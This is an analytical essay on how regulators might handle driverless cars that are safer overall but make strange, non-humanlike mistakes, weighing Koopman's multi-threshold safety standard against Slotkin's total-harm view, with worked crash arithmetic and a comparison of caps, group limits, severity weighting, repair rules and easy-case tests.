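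But liability is a poor way to catch a strange mistake early, because it generally requires an injury or other loss. Waymo, for example, reported no collisions or injuries from its closed-lane incidents. The threat of a lawsuit might still encourage a company to fix such a fault, particularly one it has already seen several times and would find hard to explain to a jury.

### Recalls and permits

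The United States has no national approval test comparable to the EU's. Its road-safety regulator, NHTSA, publishes voluntary guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is taking comments on an update until July 2027. NHTSA's strongest power over mistakes no human would make is the recall. Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety-related defect, and defines safety in terms of protection from "unreasonable risk" of accidents, deaths and injuries. A risk can be unreasonable before anyone has been hurt, so a recall can come before a crash.

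Recalls work well when a fault is easy to describe, such as steering wheels that fall off or robotaxis that drive into floodwater, two examples Koopman gives in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* They are much less useful against a car that crashes more than others for no identifiable reason. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, imagines a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars might miss subtle warnings and rely too much on quick reactions, yet have no particular fault that anyone could fix. If such cars replaced most human drivers, the roads could become more dangerous while the regulator had no specific defect to justify a recall.

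That fleet is almost the reverse of one that is safer overall but enters closed lanes:

| Test | Safer overall, but enters closed lanes | Drives like an average 18-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm compared with today's drivers | Passes | Fails |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | Fails if the test covers roadworks | Probably fails |
| Recall for a specific defect | Fails | Passes |

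A strange mistake is often a good candidate for a recall because it stands out. If ten cars drive between traffic cones, they probably all did so because of the same fault, and it is hard to argue that the behaviour is normal. Ten misjudged gaps in traffic, by contrast, may have ten different causes, and the company can say that human drivers make this mistake all the time.

California can also restrict a company's permit, as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it judged Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard. The department didn't need to show that Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers, and the company's overall safety record didn't prevent the order. Potter reports that the department has given no timeline for letting the cars return.

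It makes sense to act before a collision, because a short run of lucky outcomes proves very little. Waymo's cars were involved in eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, 2026. Suppose that none led to a collision and that each had the same chance, c, of causing one. The chance of eleven harmless incidents in a row is

(1 − c)¹¹

If each such incident had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing eleven harmless ones in a row would be about 5%. Eleven harmless incidents therefore let us be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in four would end in a collision. The true figure is probably far lower, since the cars are good at avoiding obstacles, but a regulator that waited for crash statistics to confirm this would be testing the cars' safety on road workers.

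A permit restriction can take effect quickly, before anyone understands the fault, because it only has to keep the cars away from the place where they fail. A recall requires a remedy, and Waymo's first remedy for closed lanes didn't last. But a restriction also removes any benefit the cars were providing. If Waymo's cars were safer than people on the rest of the freeway, keeping them off the freeway could lead to some crashes that they would have prevented.

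Both powers depend on someone noticing the mistake, usually after it has happened on a public road. They also apply only to dangerous mistakes. A robotaxi that circled an empty car park for ten minutes might alarm its passenger more than one that misjudged a gap, but it would give a regulator little reason to order a recall or restrict a permit.

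## Should a standard set a separate limit on them?

A separate limit would let a regulator reject a system that does less total harm than people but makes too many mistakes that no competent person would make. Koopman makes the fullest case for judging driverless cars by more than their average safety, though he doesn't propose limiting mistakes just because they are strange. Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, gives average safety much more weight because he thinks delaying driverless cars leaves people to die in ordinary crashes.

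Requiring repairs for repeated faults, and limiting where the cars may drive until the repairs work, looks better than capping strange mistakes. A cap would be hard to apply and could favour the more dangerous of two systems. The delay worth accepting for a repair depends largely on how many people the mistakes put off.

### Koopman's argument, premise by premise

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each serious crash people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the company almost no credit for crashes that didn't happen.

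He applies this to the Cruise crash, in which he finds five failures. The car sped up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, didn't react to the collision in the next lane, and braked late. Neither the car nor its support team called the emergency services. The car then set off again with the pedestrian underneath. Koopman thinks a human driver might have done something like the first four, through inattention or shock, but that no reasonable driver would have done the fifth. He expects readers to find it the hardest to forgive.

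He also imagines robotaxis that cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, but all 40 are horrific and would look like deliberate killing if a person had been driving. He allows that people might accept this, and might become more forgiving of a fleet with a proven record 10 or 100 times better than that of human drivers. But if the cars are only twice as safe as people, he expects a growing stream of frightening headlines that the industry would struggle to overcome.

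This is a forecast about public opinion, and the evidence is mixed. The experiments on trust mostly support it, but Waymo's ridership kept growing through the school-bus citations and the power cut. Even if the forecast is right, regulators don't have to judge cars as the public does, because most drivers overrate their own driving and Koopman admits that hindsight will distort their judgments. The forecast matters to regulators mainly because autonomous cars can't prevent crashes if people refuse to ride in them.

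Koopman's next premise is that averages hide risk hot spots, which are situations or groups of people for which a system is clearly worse than human drivers. In another thought experiment, he supposes that every American car becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he finds it hard to believe that anyone would call it a success. He adds that companies already use the hot spot idea when they boast that computers never drive drunk.

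The example shows that people care about more than the total number of deaths. But part of the outrage surely comes from the thought that a company could easily fix such a specific fault and save the 10,000 as well. If no fix were possible and the only alternative were 40,000 deaths a year, the choice would be much harder. The example is therefore a better argument for requiring repairs than for keeping the cars off the road.

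The last premise is that risk may shift onto people who gain nothing. Koopman imagines wealthy robotaxi passengers who face no risk, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so tripling that would mean about 22,600 pedestrian deaths. Even then, if all other road deaths disappeared, the total would fall by more than 17,000.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite a similar example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles, which recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

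The European Union has acted on such a shift before. Bonnefon describes how it banned bull bars, the metal guards that protect the front of a car from large animals, after a 1996 British study estimated that they killed two or three extra pedestrians a year in the United Kingdom. Bull bars did little for drivers in towns, so banning them had almost no downside, whereas banning Goodall's vehicle would result in 900 more deaths.

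Koopman and Widen add that courts judge a driver on the facts of the case, and that a person who has saved a thousand lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". That is a good reason to hold a company liable for each crash it causes, but a weaker reason to refuse a licence, because a licence covers millions of future trips, including those on which the car will do better than a person.

### Do these premises support a limit on strangeness?

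A separate limit on strange mistakes is only partly justified, because a dangerous pattern need not be strange. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists examples that include a robotaxi that drove into wet concrete and another that ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software was tracking only the front half. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the types of mistake on their list. Another of their examples is a driver-assistance system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Human drivers do this so often that a limit on strange mistakes would have missed it, yet it led to a recall.

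Koopman's own proposal doesn't mention strangeness. He wants a system to pass several separate thresholds:

- no more total harm than comparable human-driven vehicles
- defensive driving as good as that of a competent commercial driver
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group
- no unrepaired defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to road rules, with exceptions a reasonable driver would make
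- no behaviour that could cost a person their licence
- conformity with the industry's safety standards
- no increase in harm from the transport system as a whole

Koopman borrows this approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". A design has to meet every threshold, and excellence on one can't make up for failure on another. Koopman objects to combining everything in a single score because that lets greater safety for one group offset less safety for another.

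But every threshold is also another reason to refuse a system that would save lives. If a system had a 90% chance of passing each of eight unrelated thresholds, it would have only a 43% chance of passing all of them. In practice the thresholds overlap, so the odds would be better. Koopman answers that each threshold should be set at a reasonable level, and that once a system meets them all, nobody should hold it back in the hope of perfection.

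### The case for judging by total harm

Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, contrasts the San Francisco power cut with an ordinary day on American roads. The stranded Waymo cars made the news, though none crashed and nobody was hurt. About 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, and those deaths went unreported. He argues that this double standard kills people by slowing the adoption of safer cars. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he said that driverless cars might eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death in the United States.

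He relies on Waymo's own figures, which covered more than 220 million miles by July 2026. They showed 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 84% fewer cyclist crashes than human drivers have on the same roads. This is good evidence against the worry about risk transfer, because people outside the car seem to be safer too. But a total for pedestrians could easily hide a higher risk to a small group such as road workers.

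The record on deaths is much less informative. Slotkin counts two deaths in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, neither of them the car's fault. In one, a driver doing about 98 mph set off a seven-car collision. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about 2.4 people over 220 million miles, so two deaths are weak evidence either way. Koopman would also count crashes that were not the car's fault. He and Widen imagine a fleet that gets hit from behind twice as often as human drivers do, with the other driver at fault every time.

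RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, contains the best-known estimate of how delay affects road deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. According to the report's summary, waiting did not reduce long-run deaths under any conditions RAND explored.

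The early cars save more lives partly because they improve by being driven. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog post, argues more starkly that the more risk developers take, the faster the technology improves. It presents this as a theoretical exercise that most people wouldn't endorse.

The RAND figures are for a 20-year wait for near-perfection, so they don't show whether a short delay, such as a year to repair one fault, is worthwhile. Kalra, whose spouse was president of a self-driving start-up at the time, also accepts that a public backlash could lead to the most deaths of all. She thinks the right standard for releasing the cars is probably somewhere between barely better than average and nearly perfect.

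Slotkin also compares driverless cars to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. Schneier sets this beside the opposite comparison, from someone who has written a book on driverless cars and thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that killed so many people. Schneier finds both compelling. Slotkin's comparison is better as an argument about totals, because a trial compares deaths with the treatment to deaths without it. But unlike pedestrians, patients in a trial have agreed to take part. And when a good drug harms one identifiable group of patients, doctors stop giving it to that group.

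### Is the human yardstick arbitrary?

Bonnefon asks why driverless cars should have the same kinds of accidents as people, if they have fewer accidents overall. Today's pattern of deaths results from drivers' reflexes and the roads. Nobody chose it because it was fair, and software could improve on it. Google's first self-driving prototype, for example, treated children as more impulsive than adults and gave them more room. A rule requiring driverless cars to match the human pattern of accidents could discourage changes like this.

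This is a serious objection to penalising strangeness for its own sake. One reply is that a failure on an easy case suggests other, undiscovered faults. Another is that people choose their precautions based on what competent drivers do. A road worker may turn their back on traffic because drivers almost never cross a row of cones, but few people would turn their back on a driver who is trying to squeeze through a narrow gap. A strange mistake can therefore endanger people who had no reason to take precautions.

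Slotkin also objects that how bad a mistake looks is different from how much harm it does. New York began redesigning junctions in 2014, partly by adding pedestrian islands. In the first years, total crashes and injuries rose while deaths fell. The programme saved lives, but it would have failed under a rule that counted incidents without regard to severity. A car that sometimes stops in a silly place could fail for the same reason.

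Koopman replies that a seemingly harmless incident may have avoided harm only by luck, or may have caused harm elsewhere. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody could definitively show that any of these had hurt someone. But a robotaxi that delays a fire engine can cause a death that doesn't appear in the car's crash record.

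Both sides can cite the history of airbags. According to Slotkin, the first airbags always inflated with great force, and in low-speed crashes they could kill people who sat close to the dashboard, mostly children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags in cars but let manufacturers reduce the force, and the new designs had reached most cars by 1998. Slotkin uses this to argue for keeping a technology while engineers improve it. Koopman could equally cite the deaths as a hot spot that regulators were right to address even though the average was good.

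### What a year's delay costs

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 crashes a year in some region if they did all the driving. An automated system would cause 25 over the same distance, 5 of them non-humanlike. Delaying the system's release by a year would let its developer cut those 5 to 1, for a total of 21.

The benefit depends on how much of the driving switches to the system:

crashes avoided a year = share of driving × (100 − the system's crashes)

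If the system takes over 30% of the driving now, it avoids 0.30 × 75 = 22.5 crashes a year. Delaying it by a year means none of those crashes are avoided. After the delay, the improved system avoids 0.30 × 79 = 23.7 crashes a year, only 1.2 more. It would take 22.5 / 1.2, or about 19 years, to make up for the delay.

If the repair also persuades more people to use the system, the result changes quickly:

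| Share of driving after the repair | Crashes avoided a year | Gain from having waited | Years to repay the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.7 | 1.2 | 19 |
| 35% | 27.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 31.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 39.5 | 17.0 | 1.3 |

If use of the system rises to 50%, 15 of the 17 extra crashes avoided each year come from that wider use and only 2 from the repair itself. Even a rise to 35% cuts the time to break even from 19 years to less than five.

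Nobody has measured this effect for driverless cars. Strange mistakes did put people off the parenting chatbot, but reactions to a free chatbot are a poor guide to who will ride in a driverless taxi. Delay could also hold adoption back. Slotkin reports that people who have ridden in driverless cars are far more confident in them than people who haven't. If riding builds that confidence, keeping the cars off the road for a year would mean fewer people learn to trust them. But the people who tried the cars may have been the ones who already trusted them.

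The example also assumes that people travel no further than before. Bonnefon's imaginary cars kill five people where human drivers would kill seven, but they would kill ten if people enjoyed the ride so much that they travelled twice as far. An increase like that would shrink the benefit lost by delaying the cars.

More importantly, a developer may be able to repair the system while it is in use. If the repair still takes a year, the system avoids 22.5 crashes during that year and 23.7 in each year after it, so delaying the launch can prevent more crashes overall only if it affects adoption. It might do so if early mistakes put people off for good. Suppose that, after the first year, the system would do 20% of the driving if launched before the repair and 30% if launched after it. Waiting would then avoid 7.9 more crashes a year, and it would take just under three years to make up for the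 22.5 crashes not avoided during the delay.

Another option is to keep the cars away from the places where they fail. Suppose all five strange crashes happen in roadworks, where human drivers would cause 3 of their 100, and the system's other 20 happen elsewhere. If people drive through the roadworks themselves, the system avoids 0.30 × (97 − 20) = 23.1 crashes a year. This is more than it would avoid without the restriction, and the benefit starts at once.

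But if human drivers would cause 10 crashes in the roadworks, the same restriction reduces the number of crashes avoided to 21. The system's mistakes there are as strange as before, but it is now safer than the drivers who would replace it. Whether a restriction prevents crashes depends on how the system compares with people in that place, and the strangeness of its errors matters only through its effect on trust.

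### Five possible rules

A regulator could write a separate limit in several ways, which differ in how much they depend on a judgment about human drivers.

| Rule | Who decides what a human would do | How a company could game it | Would it discourage systems that succeed where people fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on non-humanlike failures | A panel, a model or drivers in a simulator, case by case | Add easy miles, or stop whenever unsure | Yes, if they also make strange mistakes |
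| Limits by situation or group | Crash data on human drivers, where they exist | Choose a weak comparison or broad categories | Only where they do worse than people |
| Severity weighting | Nobody, unless strange errors carry extra weight | Play down what nearly happened | Hardly, if their errors are mild |
| Reporting and repair of repeated patterns | Nobody | Treat each incident as a separate fault | Little, if the cars can keep running |
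| Tests on easy cases | Drivers who take the same tests | Train for the tests | Yes, until they pass |

### A cap on non-humanlike failures

A cap might allow no more than one non-humanlike failure per million miles. To apply it, someone would have to decide whether nearly every competent person would have avoided each failure. A panel watching a video knows how it ends, so the right choice will seem more obvious to them than it would to a driver. It would be fairer to recreate the scene in a simulator and put drivers through it without warning. If all 300 drivers tested avoided the failure, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar drivers would fail.

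Using a model of a human driver would be cheaper, but the company shouldn't choose the model. Koopman criticises a model proposed by Waymo because it starts to react only once a conflict is visible. A good driver might have slowed down in a crowded street before anything went wrong.

Counting failures is also difficult when one piece of software drives a whole fleet. A person who drove into closed lanes eleven times in six weeks would probably lose their licence. But a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover about 23 million miles in those six weeks. Eleven failures over that distance is about one for every 200 years of driving by a person who covers 10,000 miles a year. Koopman acknowledges that it is unclear how licence points should apply to a fleet, though he thinks ignoring reckless driving can't be right.

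A standard should not cap the share of mistakes that are strange, because a system with 20 ordinary crashes and 5 strange ones could halve that share by causing 25 more ordinary crashes. A cap on strange mistakes per mile avoids this problem, but a company could meet it by adding miles on quiet roads where nothing strange is likely to happen. Counting failures per road closure the cars meet would be better, but the company could still program its cars to stop in the road whenever they were unsure, which would obstruct fire crews.

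The worst problem with a cap is that it can reject the safer of two systems. Suppose one system causes 25 crashes, 5 of them strange, and a rival causes 60, none strange. A cap of two strange crashes would reject the first system and admit the rival, which causes 35 more crashes. A cap would also reward a developer for turning strange errors into familiar ones without reducing the total number of errors. Schneier and Sanders suggest engineering language models to make more humanlike mistakes, which might be easier to catch. But when a system advises people, this could also remove the benefit of having an adviser that fails on different cases than they do.

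### Limits by situation or affected group

These limits come closest to Koopman's argument. A regulator could require that a system be no worse than human drivers in roadworks, near schools or around emergency vehicles, and no worse for pedestrians, cyclists or road workers. The comparison can use records of what human drivers do, so nobody has to imagine what a person would have done in each case.

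However, a company can use these records misleadingly. Koopman and Widen note that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a company can make its cars look safer by comparing them with drivers on more dangerous roads. It can also use good safety equipment to hide the effects of bad software. They cite an analysis that estimated 11% more crashes with a driver-assistance feature on than off. Cars using the feature still had a much better record than the American fleet as a whole, which mostly lacked their other safety equipment.

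A regulator could also find hot spots that don't exist. If it checked 100 groups and used the usual statistical threshold for each, about five would look worse off by chance. It would need to name the important groups and situations in advance, or confirm a suspicious result with new data.

Koopman's wording, which rules out a "substantive" increase in risk, is better than a strict ban on any increase. Under a strict ban, one extra cyclist death could block a system that saved hundreds of other people. But limits of this kind catch strange mistakes only when the mistakes cluster. A fleet that makes fifty mistakes in fifty unrelated situations may stay within every limit.

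### Severity weighting

Under severity weighting, a death counts for much more than a dented bumper, and a car that stops harmlessly in the wrong place counts for almost nothing. This fits Slotkin's view, since a familiar but deadly crash then outweighs many embarrassing but harmless mistakes. Koopman objects that somebody has to choose the weights. A regulator would have to decide how many passenger injuries equal one pedestrian death, and whether preventing a death entitles a company to let its cars run red lights.

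A regulator could also give strange crashes extra weight to reflect the distrust they cause. If each strange crash counts as m ordinary ones, the system in the worked example scores 20 + 5m against 100 for human drivers, so it does better than they do as long as m is below 16. A system that is only 10% safer, with 85 ordinary crashes and 5 strange ones, does better only if m is below 3.

The strangeness of its mistakes is therefore unlikely to change the verdict on a system four times as safe as people, but it could easily change the verdict on one that is barely safer. This fits Koopman's guess that people would become more forgiving of a fleet with a very large safety advantage. The public may want more than a fourfold advantage, however. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which people found cars four or five times as safe as human drivers tolerable, but broad acceptance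 required a hundredfold improvement.

### Reporting and repairing repeated patterns

Slotkin wants compulsory reporting rather than a separate limit. American companies have to report their crashes to the federal government, but not how many miles they drove or where. He wants every operator to report crash rates per mile and by location, and regulators to check the figures against police and insurance records.

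That would help reveal hot spots, but it would miss a car that drove through a closed lane without hitting anything. To catch these cases, companies would also have to report near misses and the number of closures their cars encountered. A repair rule could then require a remedy by a fixed date after, for example, three failures of the same kind. If the failures recurred after the remedy, the cars would have to stay out of that situation until they passed an independent test.

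A company could claim that each incident had a different cause, as Waymo in effect did when it called its closed-lane episodes "largely isolated". The regulator should therefore define a pattern by what the car did on the road, regardless of what went wrong in the software. A company could also hide incidents, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. That omission led to a criminal charge and a $500,000 fine, and General Motors later closed Cruise down. Penalties like these make hiding an incident risky only if someone is likely to discover it.

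Disclosing mistakes may cost companies less than they fear. Slotkin says the University of Michigan's health system began in 2001 to disclose its medical errors, explain them and offer compensation when it was at fault. A 2010 study found fewer new claims and fewer lawsuits. He also supports a proposal that companies measure how safe people feel and publish the results, as American hospitals must do with patient surveys. The companies' surveys could help supply the missing figure in the delay example if they recorded whether people stopped riding after a strange mistake.

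A repair rule suits both sides of the argument better than a cap. It deals with Koopman's hot spots, and it keeps a safer system on the road while engineers fix the fault. Its main weakness is that some people must be exposed to the first few failures.

### Tests on easy cases

Tests before release could catch some of those failures earlier. A regulator could collect cases that almost every competent driver handles correctly, such as a coned-off lane or an officer holding back traffic, and test both human drivers and the system on them. The drivers' results would show whether the cases were easy. If the cases stayed secret and changed each time, a company would find it harder to train its cars for the test alone.

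Regulators needn't ban a system from every road because it fails one test. A car that can't handle freeway closures could still drive in the city, where it may prevent crashes. If they required it to pass every test first, they would impose the kind of delay Kalra and Groves warn about.

No list of tests will include every easy case. Koopman imagines a robotaxi hitting a child on a sled in a crosswalk because nobody had trained it for sleds. Any driver would stop for the child, but an examiner might never think to test that case.

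For mistakes like that, compensation may matter more than prevention. *Trustworthy AI*, a paper on what it means to trust such systems, argues that strange errors create risks nobody could be expected to foresee, so victims should receive restitution even if no one is to blame. Driverless-car companies could pay into a fund for this. Their contributions would rise with the harm their cars do, giving them a reason to keep looking for faults.
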